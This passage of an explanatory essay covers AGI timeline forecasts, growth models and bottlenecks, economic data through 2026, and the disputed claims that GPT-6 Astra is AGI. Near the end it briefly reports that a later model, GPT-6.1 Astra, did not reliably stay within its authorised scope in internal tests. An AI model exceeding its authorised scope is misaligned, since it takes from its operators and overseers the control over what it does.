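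| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | the same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Much of this spread comes from the definitions. The two Metaculus questions show this best. They appeared on the same site at the same time and each drew nearly 2,000 forecasters, yet their dates are four years apart. The easier question requires a system to pass a kind of Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game, and the harder one also requires it to assemble a model car. A reader who saw only one of these dates under the heading "AGI" would get quite a different impression depending on which one it was.

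The institute's dates also don't account for the possibility that AGI won't arrive this century. Its experts gave a median probability of 80% that AGI will exist before 2100. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is about 40%, so the date by which AGI is as likely as not to exist is later than 2050.

Automating all white-collar work is nearly the same achievement as beating a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, so definitions can't explain the largest gap in the table. The AI Futures Project thinks this could easily happen before 2028, while the institute's experts expect it around the middle of the century. The experts' survey took place half a year before METR's report, which may account for some of the difference. The rest looks like disagreement about how far and how fast the feedback will go.

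## The comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions

Even an accurate forecast of when AI will be able to do all white-collar work wouldn't establish whether its impact will be comparable to that of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, because firms can take decades to make full use of a new technology. A few kinds of work that AI can't do might also limit the effect of automating the rest. Testing the claim requires a definition of a change that large, some understanding of how the earlier revolutions happened, and evidence of AI's effect on the economy so far.

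### What would count as transformative

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition does not require a particular level of intelligence. Karnofsky wanted to focus on how many people AI would affect and how deeply, rather than on whether machines have minds like ours. He also wanted to include systems that lack many human abilities. For example, a program that proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it could do little else.

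*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. Karnofsky had tried to be more specific. In his longer version, AI qualifies if it can do any one of three things:

- do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition
- do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or over half of its wages, for about what people cost
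- drive the transition itself, for example as a surveillance system or a weapon

The second condition is about ability, so a system could meet it on the day of its release, before it affected economic statistics.

Later work often uses economic growth as the measure. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, calls growth explosive if world output rises by 30% a year, ten times its average rate since 1900. At a growth rate $g$, output doubles in

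$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years, which is about 23 years at 3% and 2.6 years at 30%. After 30 years, an economy growing at 3% is 2.4 times as large, and one growing at 30% is about 2,600 times as large. Davidson's own illustration is electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

Economic growth is easier to measure than significance, but it doesn't capture every kind of change Karnofsky had in mind. For example, a government might use AI surveillance to make itself almost impossible to remove, even if economic output grew no faster than before.

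### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson tried to estimate how fast a new era might grow by looking at earlier ones. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes 54 estimates of world output covering two million years as a few growth modes, long periods that each have their own typical growth rate. One version of his model adds four exponential curves together. The other combines three curves and allows each transition to be sudden or gradual.

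| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Dominant from | Doubling time, flexible version | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the flexible version, farming took over abruptly, while industry took over gradually. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools.

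Hanson then assumed that the next mode would outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes had outpaced their predecessors. In the flexible version, each transition had divided the doubling time by roughly 150 to 240. Dividing 6.3 years by those factors gives a world economy that doubles about every one to two weeks. The same reasoning applied to the simple sum gives a doubling time between about three weeks and four years.

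The two versions fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%, but their forecasts differ by up to about 160 times. Each forecast is also based on only three or four transitions, one of which compares human hunters with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. Hanson's modes are a reason not to assume 3% a year is the fastest an economy can grow, but they give almost no information about how fast the next mode would be.

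### How little anyone knows about early growth

Hanson's data came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred early output from population. De Long's population figures back to 10,000 BC came from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) shows how weak that source is. McEvedy and Jones admit that for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa, there is nothing to base a calculation on before the 19th century, but they still give figures for two thousand years. They give 35% of countries exactly the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. They also preferred one world total for the year 1 because it fitted an exponential curve better. Exponential growth in these numbers may therefore reflect the atlas's assumptions.

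In Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson himself calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

The poor data also make it hard to tell whether growth came in jumps at all. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy, which as an equation is

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = cY^2$$

where $Y$ is output and $c$ a constant. Growth of this kind is hyperbolic, meaning that output becomes infinite at a definite date. When Hanson fitted such a curve, the date was 2004.

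In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence for a long hyperbolic trend. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book, and argued that the industrial revolution could just as well have been a one-off change. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but thought continuous acceleration was still the simpler explanation because growth clearly kept speeding up after 1500, when the records are better.

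The economist David Roodman, in his reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, accepted that growth may well have come in jumps. But if growth has jumped before, it could do so again. So neither account of the past rules out another acceleration, though there is less reason to expect one if the industrial revolution was a one-off change.

### People, ideas and AI labour

The case for a new acceleration is stronger with a known mechanism. Davidson describes a loop in which people have ideas, such as a better way to farm, that let the land feed more people, who then have more ideas. If every 100 ideas double the population, a small population might take 3,000 years to have the first 100. The larger population that results would take only 1,000 years to have the next 100, and the one after that would take 300 years.

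Kremer compared five regions that had long been cut off from one another. The more people a region had in 10,000 BC, the more advanced its technology was in 1500. The two rankings would match perfectly by chance only once in 120 times. But larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not have been the cause.

The loop broke during the demographic transition, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Davidson dates this to about 1880. New ideas then made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady ever since. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that an economy that relies on human labour can't double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility, so population couldn't easily bring the acceleration back. AI labour could restore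 the loop, because a company with enough chips can start another copy of a model in minutes.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put this into a standard model:

$$Y = A K^{\beta}, \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\phi} I^{\lambda}$$

Here $K$ is capital, which now includes AI workers, $A$ is the level of technology, and $I$ is the investment in research. The exponent $\phi$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra research helps. Growth accelerates without limit if $\lambda/\phi + \beta > 1$. An estimate for the US economy puts $\lambda/\phi$ at about 0.32, so $\beta$ has to be above 0.68, which means that doubling all the machines and AI workers has to raise output by more than about 60%. That is a modest requirement, since two identical factories should make about twice as much as one.

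Their second argument does not depend on new ideas. They estimate that, at 2023 prices, enough chips to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, an economy that saved about 20% of its income, as many Western countries have, could buy AI workers and machines fast enough to grow by 30% a year. The argument is weakest on software, because nobody has shown that a program on that amount of hardware can do an average person's job.

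Erdil and Besiroglu thought the odds of explosive growth by 2100 were about even, while Davidson put the probability at 10% or more. Davidson also saw at least a 25% chance that growth would slow until the world economy doubled only every 50 years or so. Their models readily produce explosive growth because they assume AI can replace people in nearly every job, including running factories and starting businesses. The result is quite different if AI can do most tasks but not all.

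### Bottlenecks

Economists describe how well one task can make up for another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, every task is needed to some extent. A restaurant with unlimited food and one cook can't serve unlimited dinners. Suppose that output of a share $a$ of all tasks becomes unlimited while the rest stay as they were. Total output is then multiplied by

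$$\left(\frac{1}{1-a}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Share of tasks with unlimited output | $\sigma = 0.25$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 4.6 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited output in half of all tasks only doubles total output, and even unlimited output in 90% of them only multiplies it by ten. An economy that grew tenfold over 30 years would grow by 8% a year, which would be extraordinary but far from explosive.

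The table leaves out the people whose tasks AI has taken over. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the multiples in the middle column would be squared, giving 4, 100 and 10,000. A translator can't become a surgeon in a year, so the real effect would lie between the multiples in the table and their squares.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the remaining tasks weak links. Computers invert matrices (large grids of numbers) almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones also gives the example of software, which makes up about 2% of US output. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer.

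Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tested the idea on US history and found that machines' productivity at a given task had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automating a task therefore brings gains for decades. Markus' Academy's summary of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation. The gains arrive slowly because the tasks that people still do limit total output. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Jones and Tonetti's paper projects output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

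The projection depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Even 13% would double output in under six years, faster than any leading economy has ever grown for long. The weak-links argument therefore doesn't by itself contradict the impact claim. It shows that nearly all tasks have to be automated first. An AI that could do every task a person can would leave no weak links of this kind, though others, such as energy, land or regulation, might remain.

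Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% in ten years. His calculation was even simpler. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably affect within the decade, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14.4%. Four times as many tasks and twice the saving would still give only about 5% in ten years. But both figures came from studies of systems available by early 2024, and the calculation leaves out new products and faster research. It is a reasonable estimate of what those systems could do for existing work, but it doesn't cover the case where AI becomes able to do most research or most jobs.

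### The slow spread of electricity

Another objection, made by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), is that even a very capable technology spreads slowly. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. They expect the large effects to take decades because adoption is limited by how fast organisations and laws can change.

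AI has been compared with electric power. Early factories had one steam engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. When owners replaced the engine with a single large electric motor, they gained little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the factory around the flow of work. This required new buildings and differently trained staff. The historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied about 5% of the power for American factory machinery in 1900, nearly two decades after the first central power stations, and about half by 1920.

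Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so they aren't calling AI unimportant. They disagree with those who expect a sudden break, but not necessarily with the claim that AI will eventually change the world as much as industrialization did, which also took generations.

AI could spread faster than electricity because the infrastructure it needs already exists. A firm can give its staff a new model in an afternoon, and a model that can use ordinary software may fit into existing jobs without a new building. If AI could do a whole remote job, a firm could use it almost as it uses a new employee. These arguments are convincing about access to AI but less convincing about the reorganisation that produced most of electricity's gains. People at a hospital, for example, still have to decide themselves who is responsible when a model is wrong.

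### The record to late 2026

The fastest change so far has been in revenue. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion in late September, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), compared with a little over $20 billion for 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reports a similar figure for Anthropic at the end of July. The two companies' combined revenue is only a little over 0.1% of world output. If it tripled every year, it would reach about 9% in four years, but few businesses keep growing that fast once they are large.

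Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That equals more than 2% of US output, though the companies spend some of it abroad. Building data centres adds to measured output whether or not anyone does useful work with them, so growth from this source reflects investors' high expectations of AI and isn't evidence that AI has made workers more productive.

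Adoption has been steadier. The share of firms using AI, based on answers to one US Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of firms would use it by about 2031. That would be faster than the spread of electric motors, although a firm can count as a user without changing much. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%.

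The clearest sign of a bottleneck comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads showed no corresponding rise. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, we would expect these figures if coding made up about 36% of the work of producing software and the rest went no faster. The flat downloads suggest another bottleneck. More software may not help much if users have no more time to try it, or if the extra programs aren't very good.

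*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If AI is the cause, it is already affecting who gets hired, but it has not yet reduced employment across the economy.

Figures for the whole economy are less striking. World output grew by a little over 3% in 2025, close to its average since 1900. Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the Financial Times in February 2026 that US productivity had risen by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. Productivity rose about as fast for years during the internet boom, which did not start a new growth mode, so one good year is only weak evidence that one is starting now.

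### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what the statistics should look like if such a change were coming. In the main simulation, information capital, such as computers and software, improves by 10% a year, and its elasticity of substitution with labour is 1.25. Because this elasticity is above 1, no human task is essential. As information capital gets cheaper, firms use more of it, and growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation stays the same. Hanson reports in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the data available to Nordhaus contradicted four of the model's six predictions.

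Recent data exist for at least four signs that the model implies:

- Productivity growth should speed up. It may have done so in the United States in 2025, but one year isn't enough to tell.
- Capital should receive a growing share of income. In the third quarter of 2025, workers in US businesses received 53.8% of output, the lowest share since records began in 1947. But the share had been falling since about 2000, long before LLMs.
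- Information capital should become a larger part of all capital. Spending on data centres is growing so much faster than other investment that this is very likely happening.
- Wages should rise faster and faster. US hourly pay rose only about 1% more than prices in 2025.

Current data therefore fit the signs related to capital, but barely fit those related to productivity and pay. By these tests, no singularity is close. The reliability of that conclusion depends on whether such tests would have detected an earlier revolution in time.

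### What the same tests would have shown in 1800

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830, because for decades there were few engines and most industries had no use for them. Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by about 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only about 12%, while profits took a growing share of income.

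| Sign | Britain, about 1770 to 1830 | United States, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster productivity growth | slight | possibly, for one year |
| Growing share of income for capital | yes | yes, but since about 2000 |
| New kind of capital taking a larger share | yes, from almost nothing | very likely |
| Faster wage growth | hardly | no |

World output figures would have been even less help to an economist in 1800. According to the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, which uses De Long's estimates, world output took about 200 years to double in the period ending in 1765, and about 100 years in the period ending in 1860. Growth had risen from roughly 0.35% to 0.7% a year. Even with perfect statistics, the economist could easily have attributed the start of that rise to a few good harvests.

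A weak signal in 2026 is better evidence against a sudden transformation than against a gradual one. It is about what we would see at the start of a change as large and as slow as the industrial revolution, or if AI were an ordinary useful technology. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that statistics like today's have a probability of 95% in the first case and 98% in the second. The likelihood ratio is then 0.97, so the evidence hardly helps us choose between them. But suppose the probability would be only 50% if growth were going to reach 30% a year by 2030. Compared with the ordinary-technology case, the ratio is then about 0.5, which is a good reason for someone who expects such growth to lower that expectation.

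In Hanson's model, a new mode of growth should first appear as a small part of the economy that already grows at the new speed. He points out that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. In 1800, the growth of journals would have been a better guide to the economy's coming growth rate than the growth of output. The revenue of AI companies, which has recently more than tripled in a year, is an obvious candidate today. But Hanson notes that parts of the economy often grow much faster than the whole, and nearly all slow down when they reach its limits. AI revenue will be much stronger evidence of a new mode if it keeps growing that fast after reaching several per cent of world output.

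## GPT-6 Astra and the announcements of September 2026

Within days of OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two leading executives claimed that AGI already exists. That claim doesn't depend on economic statistics, which may take years to show whether AI is changing the world as much as industrialization did.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch briefing that people might one day trace the creation of AGI to about this time, and said, "I think it might be about this model". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he thought "we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI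 was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account of the briefing that the technology writer Siegler quotes.

He had been less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor might be the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI.

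On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, where the company built OpenAI's data centre, "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's official account had not used the term. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and predicted that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

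Huang had made the same claim before Astra existed. According to R&D World, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman earlier in 2026 that AI had already achieved AGI. His standard then was an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, even one that is popular only briefly. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia. Since he already thought AGI had arrived, his September post is very weak evidence about Astra.

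### Which tests Astra had taken

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The paper points out that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so it compares Astra's published results with tests researchers have proposed over the years.

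Astra did extremely well on the ARC-AGI-3 games and was also tested on many benchmarks of professional and academic skill. OpenAI reported scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

However, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which asks whether a machine can create something that its designers can't explain. Some other proposed tests need a robot, such as the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The society concludes that several proposed dimensions of general intelligence remain untested on Astra, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

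It also warns against adding up the abilities of different systems. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, but the proof came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis also came from a different system, Claude. If one model passes the first five of ten tests and another passes the last five, AI has passed all ten, but each model has passed only half. A company could build software that sends each task to the right model, and the combination might count as one general system. But someone would have to test the combination, since choosing the right model for an unfamiliar task is itself a skill.

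### Ten tasks and a bet

One of the proposals in the society's comparison is a list of ten tasks from a bet between Marcus, the critic of LLMs, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed in December 2024 that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence. In their order, the tasks seem to fall into three levels:

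- Ordinary adults: follow a new film and explain its plot and characters, do the same for a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- The most capable people: write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

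The first two levels contain only six tasks, so an AI has to do at least two of the hardest four to reach eight. That threshold is sensible for a bet about strong evidence, because a system that reached it would be hard to dismiss. But hardly any human could reach it, so missing it wouldn't show that a system falls below human level.

The rules also do not allow ten completely separate systems to be counted together, although developers may adapt a system to a task at modest cost, such as $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges will decide what was possible by the end of 2027.

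There seems to be no official count of the completed tasks yet. The evidence is strongest for the last task, since Claude has produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. However, the agreed standard requires success on all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics. Astra's results on the ARC games are encouraging for the video-game task, though commercial games are far larger and messier. The three prize-worthy creations are the most uncertain, because judges will disagree about what deserves a prize.

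Brundage staked $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000, so the bet was attractive to him only if he put his chance of winning above 91%. In January 2025, long before Astra, the 54 people who had answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

### OpenAI's figures and other people's

OpenAI changed several scores in its launch announcement after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through archived copies of the page.

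| Score | First version | Revised on 3 September | By the next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal cybersecurity test | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

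Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 briefly doubled from about 10 points to 20. Other changes favored the models Astra was compared with. Two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a medical benchmark, and the higher cybersecurity score made Astra's predecessor look better. The current table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 87.8% and 5.5% again.

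OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores shifted at the last minute. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more suspicious. They described how companies can rerun tests under different conditions to get the highest score, and complained that OpenAI's technical document didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

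According to a note under OpenAI's table, each score is the highest at any level of reasoning effort. This probably explains why Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in the draft for journalists to 99.9%, since ARC Prize's results were 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. Choosing the highest score exaggerates ability slightly when scores are noisy. Suppose a model's true score is 60% at all six effort levels, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the six scores will then average about 62.5%. An error of that size matters when companies' scores are close, but it can't explain Astra's larger gains.

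On launch day, Astra scored 61.2 on the overall index from Artificial Analysis, the firm that also measures hallucination, and Sol scored 60.9. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra at 53 on a revised index, six points above Sol and tied with Fable 5.1 for first place. The scores fell because the scale had changed, but the revision also turned a negligible gain over Sol into a clear one, even though Astra itself was the same.

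The individual tests are more informative. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming benchmark, Artificial Analysis measured 59% for Astra and 40% for Sol, which supports OpenAI's own figure of 57.9% for Astra. Astra also answered more of the difficult factual questions correctly than Sol. Its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol, which means it still gave a false answer to about half of the questions it didn't get right.

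Its results on office work were mixed. Artificial Analysis rates models on such work with Elo scores, which come from comparisons between pairs of answers. On the usual scale, a model with a lead of $d$ points should win a comparison with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

On the firm's version of GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, Astra was about 45 points behind the older Sol, so judges should prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. On another test, which simulates projects lasting several weeks, Astra was about 90 points ahead and should win about 63% of comparisons. Astra may have stopped too early on the GDPval tasks, since it took 24 turns per task while Sol took 45. OpenAI's launch table doesn't include GDPval.

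Outside testers therefore confirmed improvements in programming, long projects, factual accuracy and the ARC games. They also found a drop in performance on ordinary office tasks. AGI would not require Astra to be better at everything, but the drop counts somewhat against a claim about general ability.

### Who has a stake in the word

The launch results don't show that Astra meets the standard in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which requires highly autonomous systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, much of which is physical. Astra completed 41.4% of the business workflows on a benchmark called AutomationBench, and a month later OpenAI's agents completed only about a third of four- to eight-hour research tasks without help.

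Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, objects to the definition itself in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She says that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and institutions. If nurses' pay doubled, for example, nursing would make up a larger share of valuable work, and a model that can't nurse would move further from AGI without changing. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans this means and what the systems would be smarter at.

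For years the term "AGI" also had financial consequences. Under an agreement that OpenAI announced in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), Microsoft kept exclusive rights to some of OpenAI's technology and a share of its revenue until AGI was reached. OpenAI could therefore have gained a lot by declaring AGI. As a safeguard, the agreement added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any such declaration.

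In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) said the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. The AGI clause was gone, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported. This removed a motive for declaring AGI too early, but also the reason to have a panel check the declaration. Brockman therefore did not have to prove anything to anyone when he used the term in September.

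Nvidia has a more direct interest. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Huang's post promised 400,000 more. Yet Caporal found in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* that none of Nvidia's 15 annual and quarterly reports since 2023 mentions AGI. A company has to be more careful in those reports than its chief executive does on social media. Huang may still be right, but these are reasons to want evidence beyond his word.

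### Moving the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises Marcus, who had replied that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which compares AI with a well-educated adult. After Astra's launch, however, he pointed to the ten tasks in his bet, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

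Forrester is right that those tasks require more than human-level ability. But Marcus and Brundage published them in December 2024, ten months before *A Definition of AGI* appeared, so Marcus didn't invent them in response to Astra. They came from proposals he had made in 2023 and 2024. The better criticism is that Marcus chose the harder of his two standards. Scoring Astra on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* would test Huang's claim more fairly.

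Setting a harder test after a machine passes one is sometimes justified, though it would be unfair to reject a test only because a machine had passed it. The Turing test, for example, lost much of its authority when ELIZA did slightly better on it than GPT-4o. ARC Prize made its puzzles harder twice, but it had warned in advance that even a near-perfect score on the third version wouldn't prove AGI.

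Critics can guard against this charge by committing to a standard in advance. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His standard is close to Chollet's criterion, and people can check it, although he didn't name such a task.

Companies have lowered the standard for AGI or removed it. Huang's standard of a billion-dollar app is much easier to meet than that of doing most economically valuable work. Brockman had expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but Fortune (2026) reports that he now thinks it has arrived in pieces. His change of mind is reasonable because abilities have improved unevenly. But a "spiritual concept" has no threshold, so no result could show that a system has failed to reach it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI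 an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

### After Astra

The public could not judge whether the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, met Brockman's threshold. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned release because of safety concerns. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That is a different problem from a lack of intelligence, but it matters for the charter's definition because a business can't leave valuable work to a highly autonomous system that exceeds its instructions.

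OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. Mowshowitz says its base model predicts text far better than GPT-5.2's, but that doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 does better than Astra on office tasks or on any of the tests Astra had not taken.
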